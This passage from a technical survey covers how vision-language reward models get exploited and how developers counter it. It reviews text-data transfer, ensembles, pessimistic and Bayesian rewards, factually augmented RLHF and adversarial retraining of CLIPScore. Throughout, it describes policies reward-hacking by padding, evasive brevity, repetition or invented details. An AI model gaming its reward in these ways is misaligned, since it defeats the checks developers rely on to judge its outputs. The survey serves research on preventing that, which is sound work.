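These results come from selection, not reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 64 outputs shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can shift it much further, and one of the text-only runs described below ended at 114. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on either kind of reward, so it is unknown whether the shortcut-aware version would remain reliable under reinforcement learning.

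### Adding preferences from text

Visual preference data is scarce, while preference data for text is plentiful. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *RoVRM*, start from the idea that preferences expressed about text carry over to answers about images. They train their reward model, which begins as a copy of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, in three phases:

1. Text: the reward model trains on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 text instructions with four responses each.
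2. Captions in place of images: it trains on visual preference pairs in which a written caption replaces the image. The caption is a human one where the COCO dataset has it, and otherwise comes from GPT-4o-mini.
3. Images: it trains on visual preference pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of about 83,000 comparisons, with the images included.

The second phase introduces the task of judging answers about pictures while the input is still text. The third introduces the pictures.

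Some text preferences conflict with what the later phases teach, so Wang and colleagues keep only the pairs that suit the next phase. For each pair, they compute the gradient of the reward loss, which shows how that pair would change the reward model's weights, and compress it to fewer dimensions. They then compare it with the gradients of 5,000 pairs from the next phase using optimal transport, a way to measure how far apart two distributions are, and keep the pairs that are closest on average. They work backwards, choosing caption pairs to suit the image pairs and then text pairs to suit the caption pairs. The final recipe uses 20,000 text pairs and 10,000 caption pairs. Doubling the text pairs to 40,000 made the results worse.

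Unlike Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested their reward under reinforcement learning as well as selection. The table compares RoVRM with a reward model trained on the visual pairs alone. The policy is LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns give the percentage of objects covered and the percentage of responses with a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark that checks which objects a description mentions.

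| | Objects covered | Hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
| Best of 8, visual pairs only | 50.8 | 29.0 | 73.6 |
| Best of 8, RoVRM | 53.2 | 23.9 | 82.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, visual pairs only | 49.1 | 29.1 | 72.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, RoVRM | 48.2 | 23.4 | 78.3 |

RoVRM reduced hallucination more than the visual-only reward did under both selection and reinforcement learning. Under selection, coverage also rose, so the chosen descriptions were more complete as well as more accurate. Under reinforcement learning, coverage fell below that of the starting model. The fall was larger with a 13-billion-parameter policy, where coverage dropped from 50.6% to 41.1% with the visual-only reward and to 47.7% with RoVRM. Wang and colleagues suspect that training slightly weakened the policy's ability to follow instructions. Another possible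 cause is that the policy learned to avoid errors by saying less. They did not test either explanation.

The text phase contributed most. Without it, the hallucination rate after reinforcement learning was 35.0%, worse than with the visual-only reward, so the caption phase did not help by itself. Without data selection, the rate was 32.2%. Random selection of the same kind of data gave 24.3%, close to the full method's 23.4%, but a lower LLaVA-Bench score (74.2 against 78.3). Much of the reduction in hallucination may therefore come from using less text data, regardless of which pairs are kept.

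### Whether text data strengthens the shortcuts

RoVRM's first two phases train the reward model without images, as Li and colleagues do for their text-only counterpart. During these phases, the model could learn to score responses by length, tone or some other habit of wording. The image phase might not undo this, because its learning rate is a twentieth of the text phase's. Wang and colleagues report no test with the images removed, so there is no direct measurement of this effect.

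The selection results suggest that the reward model uses the image, since a reward that ignored it could hardly lower hallucination and raise coverage at the same time. The text phase also reduced the need for visual data. RoVRM performed about as well with 5,000 visual pairs as the visual-only reward did with 83,000. However, results were worse with no visual pairs, especially under reinforcement learning.

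Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained separate reward models on text-only and on multimodal preference datasets, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. On the VQA pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, those trained on four of the text datasets were right 83.0% to 85.8% of the time, slightly better than the 79.5% to 84.1% for three multimodal datasets. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, the text-trained models managed only 57.6% to 62.6%, against 78.4% to 95.5%. Text preferences therefore seem to teach general judgement about answers but little about checking them against a picture. (Some of the multimodal advantage may come from familiar wording, since one of the three training sets includes VLFeedback and RLHF-V, from which VL-RewardBench also draws.)

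The comparison does not establish that text data makes a reward model ignore images it would otherwise have used. To test this, a developer could train the reward model with and without the text phase and compare Shortcut-Failure Degradation on the same split of the test pairs. The developer could also use shortcut-aware weights in the image phase, where they would favour pairs that the model had not already learned to judge from the text phases. Neither group reports trying this combination.

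### Regularising the hidden states

Several more general regularisers come from work on text. They target errors on outputs unlike the training data, whatever the cause of those errors.

One cause lies in the way developers build a reward model. They take a language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next token, and attach a scoring layer with random weights. Training through this random layer can distort the features that the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer alongside the new one. Both layers use the same hidden states, the vectors that the network computes internally, and the training loss combines their two tasks:

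L_total = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the second term is

L_reg = −log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) )

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the old output layer assigns to the preferred response, and β is a scaling constant. This term keeps the hidden states useful for writing good responses while the scoring layer learns to rank them. Yang and colleagues derive the idea from a contest in which a policy tries to maximise the reward while the reward model tries to keep that maximum low. Under some assumptions the contest reduces to text-generation losses like this one, so nobody has to train the opposing policy.

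With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on the training distribution from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. It helped even more with a tenth of the data, where accuracy on the unfamiliar test went from 70.3% to 78.7%. An ensemble of three reward models reached 76.8% and 72.2% in the two settings. (On MT-Bench, another unfamiliar test, the ensemble was slightly ahead with the larger dataset.)

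Yang and colleagues also optimised policies against the reward models and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on the entire preference dataset. The reward models being tested were trained on only 20,000 pairs, labelled by the gold model. Under best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples, the regularised 7-billion-parameter reward model reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. Under PPO, the gold scores for the other methods began to fall early in training, while the score for the regularised model kept rising.

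All of these experiments used text, and no published test of the method seems to have used images. In a vision-language model, the extra term would train the network to write the preferred caption from the image, which might preserve visual features that the scoring layer needs. It would also train the network to reproduce any habits of wording in the preferred captions, so its effect on text-only shortcuts is hard to predict.

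### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

- mean: R = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k
- uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are conservative because they lower the reward when the models in the ensemble disagree. Suppose three reward models score an accurate caption 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and score a caption that mentions a cup not in the image 0.6, 0.5 and 2.2. The third model has a flaw that favours the cup. The mean ranks the inaccurate caption higher (1.1 against 1.0). The worst case ranks the accurate caption higher (0.9 against 0.5), as does the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 (about 1.00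 against 0.80). If all three models had the flaw and scored the inaccurate caption between 1.3 and 1.5, all three rules would rank it higher.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and the gold scores used for evaluation. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-N selection over up to 12,500 samples, both conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores avoided overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model.

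Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where the conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Tests with a synthetic oracle may overstate how well ensembles work. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference labels and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but on new outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles whose members came from different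 pretraining runs resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both did better than single models.

Ensembles of reward models still failed wherever their members made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy and too long when they trained for general quality, and chat assistants overused a few stock formats. The first two failures resemble evasive brevity and padding in captions.

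Members of an ensemble trained on a single visual preference dataset would probably fail in the same way, because they would all be exposed to the same text-only shortcut and a shared vision encoder would give them the same perceptual errors. Members trained on different datasets should disagree more usefully. For example, POVID tends to favour shorter responses and RLHF-V longer ones, so reward models trained on the two could offset each other's length bias.

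Zhang and colleagues partly tested ensembles with images by averaging the scores of two reward models built on different vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The ensemble's average accuracy over three multimodal benchmarks was 82.6%, compared with 81.0% and 78.1% for the individual models. On Multimodal RewardBench, however, the ensemble scored slightly lower than the better of the two models. They did not try the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules, and they used a single reward model for their reinforcement learning run to save compute. Their experiments therefore do not show whether an ensemble reduces reward hacking with images.

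The conservative rules also need scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if a constant is added to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt, but they can make the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to (r⁺ + r⁻)², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Zhang and colleagues tried the same penalty on an image reward model, though not for an ensemble, and accuracy generally fell as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1. A very small weight may be enough to align the ensemble members, but developers should check how it affects accuracy.

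The same experiments covered length normalisation, which divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length. It did not improve accuracy, but accuracy on fixed pairs is a weak test of a method meant to stop a policy from padding its responses. The method also favours longer responses when scores are negative, because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

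Running several full reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the ensemble members a shared encoder and separate linear scoring layers, and uses the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty of an existing reward model without an ensemble. Such savings can reduce the diversity that made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues effective.

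### Pessimistic reward models

A reward model is most dangerous where it overrates a response, because optimisation seeks out exactly those responses. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model to lower such scores before any policy trains on it. They look for the reward r that solves

min over r, max over π: [ V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) ] + β L_D(r)

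V_r(π) is the average reward of a policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy, here the SFT model. L_D is the loss on the preference data. The first part of the objective lowers the reward of the best policy the opponent can find. The second part stops the reward model from giving everything a low score, because the model must still fit the preference data.

Solving such a problem usually means training two networks against each other, which is often unstable. Xu and colleagues restrict the opponent to best-of-N selection, so the best opponent always selects with the current reward. At each step they sample 64 responses, take the one with the highest reward, and lower its score relative to that of a response from the reference policy. The loss on the preference pairs counteracts this where people did prefer responses of that kind. Adversarial training against a policy that learns is a stronger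 version of the same idea, but it takes more compute.

They tested the method on summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models. A larger language model compared the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons the policy won, with KL divergence in brackets.

| Reward used for PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
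| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved far from its starting point without losing quality, so a large KL divergence is not in itself a sign of reward hacking. But the gain over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with scores of 98.3 against 91.8 on the measure used as ground truth.

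Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the selected policy can fall short of any best-of-N policy that the preference data covers. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. A reward model that cannot detect small objects would violate this assumption for captions.

The experiments used text only, and none of the multimodal studies above tries the method. The method would probably lower the scores of strange captions that no annotator preferred, but it offers less protection against a text-only shortcut that holds throughout the preference data, because the term L_D keeps that shortcut in place.

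### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model scores each response and estimates how uncertain that score is. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) obtain this estimate from a single reward model after ordinary training. They fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then use a Laplace approximation, which represents the plausible values of the added weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution's spread depends on how sharply the training loss rises around those values.

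The uncertainty of a single score follows from

Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g is the gradient of the score with respect to them. Λ is large when the score depends heavily on weights that the training data left poorly determined. The method then selects responses with a penalised reward, which is either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, with k setting the strength of the penalty.

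This work's motivating example is an answer about a company that gives back to the community, written by a policy overtrained with reinforcement learning. The answer degenerated into repetitions of "quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored it 7.1, and the gold reward model −0.9. Text like this is far from anything in the preference data, so a well-calibrated reward model should be very uncertain about it.

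In the experiments, a reward model with 70 million parameters selected from up to 12,500 responses generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the ordinary reward, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Both penalties gave considerably better results, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. The experiments covered best-of-N selection on text, not reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the approach by inferring a distribution over rewards from a few example judgements in the prompt. None of the multimodal studies above tests a Bayesian reward model.

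With images, the penalty should work best against outputs that look unusual. A caption that consists only of ":description" resembles nothing that annotators compared, so its score ought to be uncertain. The penalty may miss a caption that invents a cup of coffee on a windowsill, because thousands of ordinary captions mention cups, and a reward model that pays little attention to the image may be both wrong and confident.

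## Giving the reward model captions and correct answers to check against

A reward model that reads images poorly can still catch errors if it receives the relevant facts as text. Sun and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in 2024. They called it Factually Augmented Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (Fact-RLHF). Their models are now old, but many later systems also give the grader a reference caption or a correct answer.

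### How Factually Augmented RLHF works

In text-only work, developers had dealt with reward hacking by repeatedly collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Sun and colleagues thought this too expensive, and saw no guarantee that more comparisons would make a reward model better at detecting visual errors. They instead reused text that people had already written about the training images. The method has four steps:

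1. Crowdworkers compare 10,000 pairs of responses.
2. The reward model trains on these pairs. Besides the image, prompt and response, it reads five human captions for an image from COCO, or three rationales for a question from A-OKVQA, a VQA dataset in which people explained the correct answers.
3. The policy trains with PPO on 50,000 image conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. The reward model still reads the captions or rationales, but the policy does not.
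4. Fixed rules add or subtract points for correctness and length.

The reward model agreed with 65% of held-out human preferences, while the labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe the two figures as close, but a reward model could score above 69%. If all labellers err independently and equally often, 69% agreement means each is right about 81% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match about 81% of their labels. Sun and colleagues give no accuracy for a reward model without the captions, so their figures do not show how much the captions improved its judgement.

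### One hallucinated answer under both inputs

The reward model's ordinary input is the image, the user's prompt and the response, in that order. The augmented input adds factual information between the image and the prompt.

Suppose the photograph again shows the dog asleep beside a closed laptop. The user asks what the dog is doing, and the policy answers, "The dog is watching a video on the open laptop." The ordinary reward model has to see that the dog's eyes are shut and the laptop is closed. If its vision encoder misses both details, it might score this answer 0.9 and the accurate one 0.7. The augmented reward model also reads captions such as "A brown dog sleeping on a sofa" and "A dog naps next to a closed laptop". It can now find the error by comparing two pieces of text, and might score the false answer −0.5 and the accurate one 1.1. (All four scores are invented.)

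The reference captions help less if the policy describes a nonexistent cup of coffee on the windowsill. They mention neither the cup nor the windowsill, so the reward model has to infer whether the cup is absent or was just left out. Short captions should therefore protect best against errors about the main subject.

The captions also complicate the audit for text-only shortcuts. A twin given the captions but not the image can judge many pairs without relying on shortcuts. To expose shortcuts in the wording of the responses, developers would have to remove both the image and the captions.

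### The rules for correctness and length

On questions with a known answer, a correct response earns 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one earns none. Sun and colleagues call this bonus a "correctness penalty". The length term is the number of tokens in the response, divided by the maximum of 896 and multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning, where longer answers earn slightly more. An incomplete response loses 8 points.

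The rule is strict for descriptions. Adding 50 tokens lowers the score by 50/896 × 40, or about 2.2 points, compared with 0.6 points on a general question. If the terms are added together, the longer description's reward model score must be more than 2.2 points higher to outweigh this penalty, which corresponds to a preference of about 90% on the Bradley-Terry scale.

### What the ablation isolates

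Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter policy. In the table, MMBench is a multiple-choice test of visual skills, and POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. GPT-4 grades the open-ended answers on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination and is scored from 0 to 6. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
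|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13B reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came from the larger reward model. Plain RLHF did not improve the MMHal-Bench score, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the policy exploited the plain reward by writing longer responses instead of more accurate ones. This is plausible, since they found that RLHF made outputs wordier and GPT-4 tends to favour wordy answers. However, the ablation does not report response lengths, which would test the explanation directly.

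The last two rows differ in more than one way, because Fact-RLHF adds the captions and rationales, the correctness bonus and the length term. If the plain version failed because its answers grew too long, the length term alone might have fixed it. Separating the effects would take at least one run with only the captions and another with only the length term.

The drop on POPE suggests that the augmented policy became more cautious. It answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, compared with 47.1% for the SFT model, so it probably answered "no" about some objects that were there.

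### MMHal-Bench and evasive answers

MMHal-Bench consists of 96 questions about images. Sun and colleagues chose questions that had made an early LLaVA model hallucinate. A text-only version of GPT-4 rates each response from 0 to 6, using a list of objects in the image and a human answer. Ratings of 0 to 2 mean that the response contains a hallucination, and ratings of 3 to 6 mean that it does not. Within each range, more informative answers score higher.

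An uninformative answer with no hallucination scores 3. A policy that replied "I cannot tell from the image" to every question would therefore average about 3, higher than the 2.53 averaged by the best system Sun and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well.

Evasion does not seem to explain the gain from Fact-RLHF, though. Evasive answers would have raised the score by reducing the number of responses with hallucinations, but that number did not fall. The hallucination rate was 0.67 after SFT and 0.68 after Fact-RLHF, a difference of about one answer. With a 13-billion-parameter policy, the rate rose from 0.55 to 0.57 while the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53. The higher scores must therefore come mainly from more informative answers, so they are weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' claim that the method reduces hallucination. Comparisons between objects,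 a question type with only 12 questions, supplied over 40% of the 7-billion-parameter policy's net gain.

Human evaluators judged the trained policy's answers better than the SFT model's on 35 questions, worse on 20, and tied on 41. They did not compare the policy with plain RLHF, which would have been the fairer test of the captions.

The automatic grades are also unreliable. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but they checked only two models. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, ran six hallucination benchmarks on 20 versions of open vision-language models. When they repeated MMHal-Bench with a different random seed, the new scores correlated at 0.88 with the first set, the lowest of the six. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with human evaluation. Yan and colleagues attribute the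 weakness to the difficulty of grading the degree of hallucination. Their own benchmark, which has the grader check whether the main answer is right and count any other false claims, reached 0.96.

### Correcting the hallucinated segments

A comparison between two long responses does not show which words were wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of a response, so the corrected and original versions should differ only where the original was false. The annotators corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the hallucinations concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

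There is no separate reward model. Yu and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Their variant gives extra weight to the corrected tokens:

score(y) = (1/N) [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer responses from scoring higher. Because γ is 5, if 8 of 64 tokens are corrections, they carry 40/96, or 42%, of the weight, up from 12.5% if all tokens counted equally.

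On a set of 146 questions and description tasks graded by people, the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 74.7% for the starting model, Muffin, to 55.5%. Sun and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, trained with Fact-RLHF, scored 72.6%, but it started from a different model. A fairer comparison kept the model fixed and changed the training data. The model hallucinated about as often after training on 200 corrected responses as after training on ten times as many of Sun and colleagues' comparisons.

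The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning Muffin on ordinary VQA data had already lowered the hallucination rate to 65.1%, half of the total reduction. Standard DPO reached 57.5%, so the extra weight on corrected tokens contributed two points. On LLaVA, the same data and method lowered the rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. The corrections also did little for helpfulness. On the complex-reasoning part of LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored 91.6, below Muffin (97.7) and Sun and colleagues' model (111.4).

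Yu and colleagues expected their pairs to prevent reward hacking because both responses share most of their wording. But the text-only model that Li and colleagues trained on a later, larger release of this dataset picked the corrected response 85.5% of the time without the image. The edits evidently leave patterns in the wording, and a policy trained directly on the pairs could learn them too.

### What the annotation costs

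Sun and colleagues give two figures for the cost of their 10,000 comparisons, $3,000 and, including trials, $5,000, which works out to 30 to 50 cents per comparison. The captions added nothing to the cost because they already existed. A developer who wants to train on new images, such as medical scans, would have to obtain captions for the reward model, both for the preference pairs and for every image used in reinforcement learning.

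Yu and colleagues don't report what their corrections cost. Correcting a response takes more work than choosing between two, but they needed far fewer examples. Their 1,400 corrections would cost as much as 10,000 comparisons only if each correction cost about seven times as much as a comparison.

Giving the reward model correct answers for a small share of the prompts may be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model using an evaluator's judgements of whether each answer was correct. When the evaluator had no correct answers to check against, the reward eventually rose while accuracy fell. When it saw the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. However, the questions had whole-number answers, which are much easier to verify than captions.

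### When the reference is incomplete

No caption lists everything in a photograph. If the grader treats a reference caption as complete, it will count correct details missing from that caption as hallucinations, and the policy will learn to leave them out. *Describe Anything* (2025) found this problem in a benchmark for video descriptions, where its model lost marks for correctly describing gestures and expressions that the reference did not mention. Yu and colleagues judged that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations in MMHal-Bench because the text annotations were incomplete, and used human graders instead.

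Fact-RLHF has some protection against penalising correct details that the captions omit, because its reward model learns from people who saw the image and could accept those details. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the reward model learned to accept them.

*VCap* instructs the judge to use the reference to find possible errors and omissions, then check each against the image, which overrides the reference when the two disagree. The paper argues that an incomplete reference weakens the training signal without changing which caption is best. Suppose a scene contains 20 facts and a caption gets two of them wrong. If the reference covers five facts at random, the chance that it misses both errors is 15/20 × 14/19, or 0.55. If it covers ten, the chance is 10/20 × 9/19, or 0.24. A caption with fewer errors scores higher on average with either reference, but the gap is larger with the longer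 one.

This argument depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, but real captions mention the dog far more often than the windowsill. If the references hardly ever describe the background, a policy can invent background details with little risk of a lower reward.

### Later systems that kept the idea

An early successor, *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), had a language model score answers about videos using detailed captions instead of the videos themselves. The scores agreed well with those of GPT-4V. This method is cheap to run, but the grader cannot correct an error in the caption.

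The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a final training stage for Alibaba's model that covers captioning and VQA, among other tasks. Judge models compare each response with a correct reference. Fixed rules score whatever can be verified exactly, partly to limit reward hacking. The report includes no test of how much the references contribute.

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) checks generated captions against a list of objects instead of a reference caption. The list comes from the dataset or from an object detector. The basic reward is one minus the share of mentioned objects that are not on the list. Used alone, this reward would give full marks to a caption that names only one obvious object. Where human captions exist, the method can add two measures of how similar the generated caption is to them.

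*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to the experiment missing from Sun and colleagues' ablation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter captioner using GRPO, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, scoring each caption from 0 to 10. In one run the judge saw only the image and the caption, and in the other it also saw a reference caption written by Gemini. Both runs used the same starting model, training images and settings, so the reference was the only intended difference.

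Both policies hallucinated less as training went on, but they also wrote shorter captions and left out more facts. Both problems were worse without the reference. Because a reference caption reduced them but did not prevent them, *ClaimDiff-RL* proposes a reward that checks captions claim by claim. This result applies to a prompted judge. A reward model trained on human preferences, like the one in Fact-RLHF, might respond differently to a reference.

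## Attacking the reward with a trained policy and retraining it

Before the real training starts, developers can run a cheaper version of the repeated human comparisons that Sun and colleagues avoided. They train a policy purely to find outputs that the reward model overrates, and then retrain the reward model on those outputs. The loop has six steps:

1. Train a policy, the attacker, to maximise the current reward.
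2. Collect its high-scoring outputs.
3. Use an independent check, such as human raters or a list of the objects in each image, to find out which of these outputs are bad.
4. Pair each bad output with a better response to the same image and prompt, and label the bad one as rejected.
5. Retrain the reward model on these pairs together with the original preference data.
6. Attack the retrained reward model with a fresh policy, and repeat.

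The static perturbation tests described earlier cover only flaws that someone thought to test. A policy trained to attack the reward model finds flaws by trial and error, including ones that the SFT model's own outputs never reveal.

### Attacking CLIPScore

In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a short version of this loop on image captioning, using full reinforcement learning. They attacked five metrics that score a caption against the image. CLIPScore and UMIC appeared in the perturbation tests above. BLIPScore is CLIPScore with the BLIP network in place of CLIP. InfoMetIC and its variant InfoMetIC-plus also check for wrong words and for image regions that the caption leaves out.

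The attacker was a small captioning model that had first trained on human captions from COCO. For each image it writes two captions, one by always taking the likeliest next word (the greedy caption) and one by sampling. With m as the metric under attack, the reward is the relative difference between them:

reward = ( m(sampled) − m(greedy) ) / |m(greedy)|

If the sampled caption scores higher, training makes it more likely. The table gives each metric's score before and after the attack, and the CIDEr score of the resulting captions. CIDEr was 110.5 before the attacks.

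| Metric under attack | Score before | Score after | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 |

CIDEr penalises any wording that differs from the human references, so a lower score does not prove that the captions are bad. Ma and colleagues therefore read the captions and found that nearly all of them were incoherent or repetitive. After the attack on CLIPScore, one caption began "a dog laying on a rug with a white ball on a rug" and then mentioned the white ball twice more. The content was mostly still there, and METEOR, a metric that largely counts matching words, barely changed (27.4 before, 27.3 after).

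### Retraining CLIPScore on the bad captions

To repair CLIPScore, Ma and colleagues took one human caption and one caption from the attacker for each of 113,287 training images. They then trained CLIP to match each image with its human caption and to reject everything else in the batch, including all the attacker's captions. The loss for one image is

L_image = −log( exp(s·c(I, T⁺)) / Σ exp(s·c(I, T)) )

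where I is the image, T⁺ is its human caption, c is the cosine similarity and s is a scaling factor. The sum runs over every human and attacker caption in the batch. A second loss, L_text, matches each human caption with its own image among the other images, and training minimises the average of the two.

Suppose the human caption for the photograph of the sleeping dog is "a dog sleeping on a sofa next to a laptop", and the attacker's is "a dog on a sofa with a laptop on a sofa with a dog". If their scaled similarities to the image are 25 and 26, and we ignore the rest of the batch, the human caption gets a probability of 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the similarities to 27 and 22, the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01.

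Retraining changes only CLIP's final projection layers and leaves its image and text encoders frozen. It can therefore work only if the text encoder's output already contains information about repetition.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the human captions alone. They then trained a new captioner on each version of the metric, which amounts to a second attack. GPT-4V saw each of 5,000 test images with captions from eight captioners and rated every caption from 0 to 1 for accuracy, coherence and freedom from repetition. In points out of 100, the captioner trained on the repaired CLIPScore averaged:

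- 19.4 to 28.7 points more than captioners trained on the unrepaired metrics
- 8.9 points more than the one trained on the fine-tuned CLIPScore
- 5.7 points more than the captioner before any reinforcement learning

Training on the fine-tuned CLIPScore left the average about 3 points lower, by subtraction, than using no reinforcement learning. One caption from the model trained this way describes a cutting board and then repeats the word "wooden" until it reaches the length limit. Fine-tuning the metric on good captions alone did not teach it to penalise such text, so most of the improvement comes from the negative examples.

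### Whether the repair covers flaws not yet found

Ma and colleagues built a test called Flaws Caption to measure the repair directly. It has 5,000 images with ten captions each, five written by people and five with the kinds of flaws the attacks had exposed. The metric succeeds on an image if it gives its highest score to a human caption, which random choice would do half the time. The table also gives each version's correlation with human ratings on Flickr8K-Expert, an older set of captions without such flaws.

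| | Flaws Caption | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIPScore | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Retrained with the attacker's captions | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The repair lowered the reward model's correlation with human judgements by only a small amount, 1.1 points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting by correlation alone would therefore have favoured the ordinary fine-tuned version, which leads captioning models to produce repetitive captions.

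The score of 96.6 shows that the metric learned the flaws in its training data. It says little about other flaws. The attacker probably never wrote a negated caption such as "there is no dog on the sofa", for instance, so the new negatives gave CLIPScore no reason to stop overrating negation. The GPT-4V ratings are better evidence, because the second captioner was free to find new exploits and its captions still improved on average. But it was the same small model, with a vocabulary of about 9,500 words, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a larger vocabulary or a different captioner might reveal more. (Adding a grammar term to a CLIP reward, another remedy for repetition, likewise targets a flaw that developers already know.)

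### Why the outputs need an independent check

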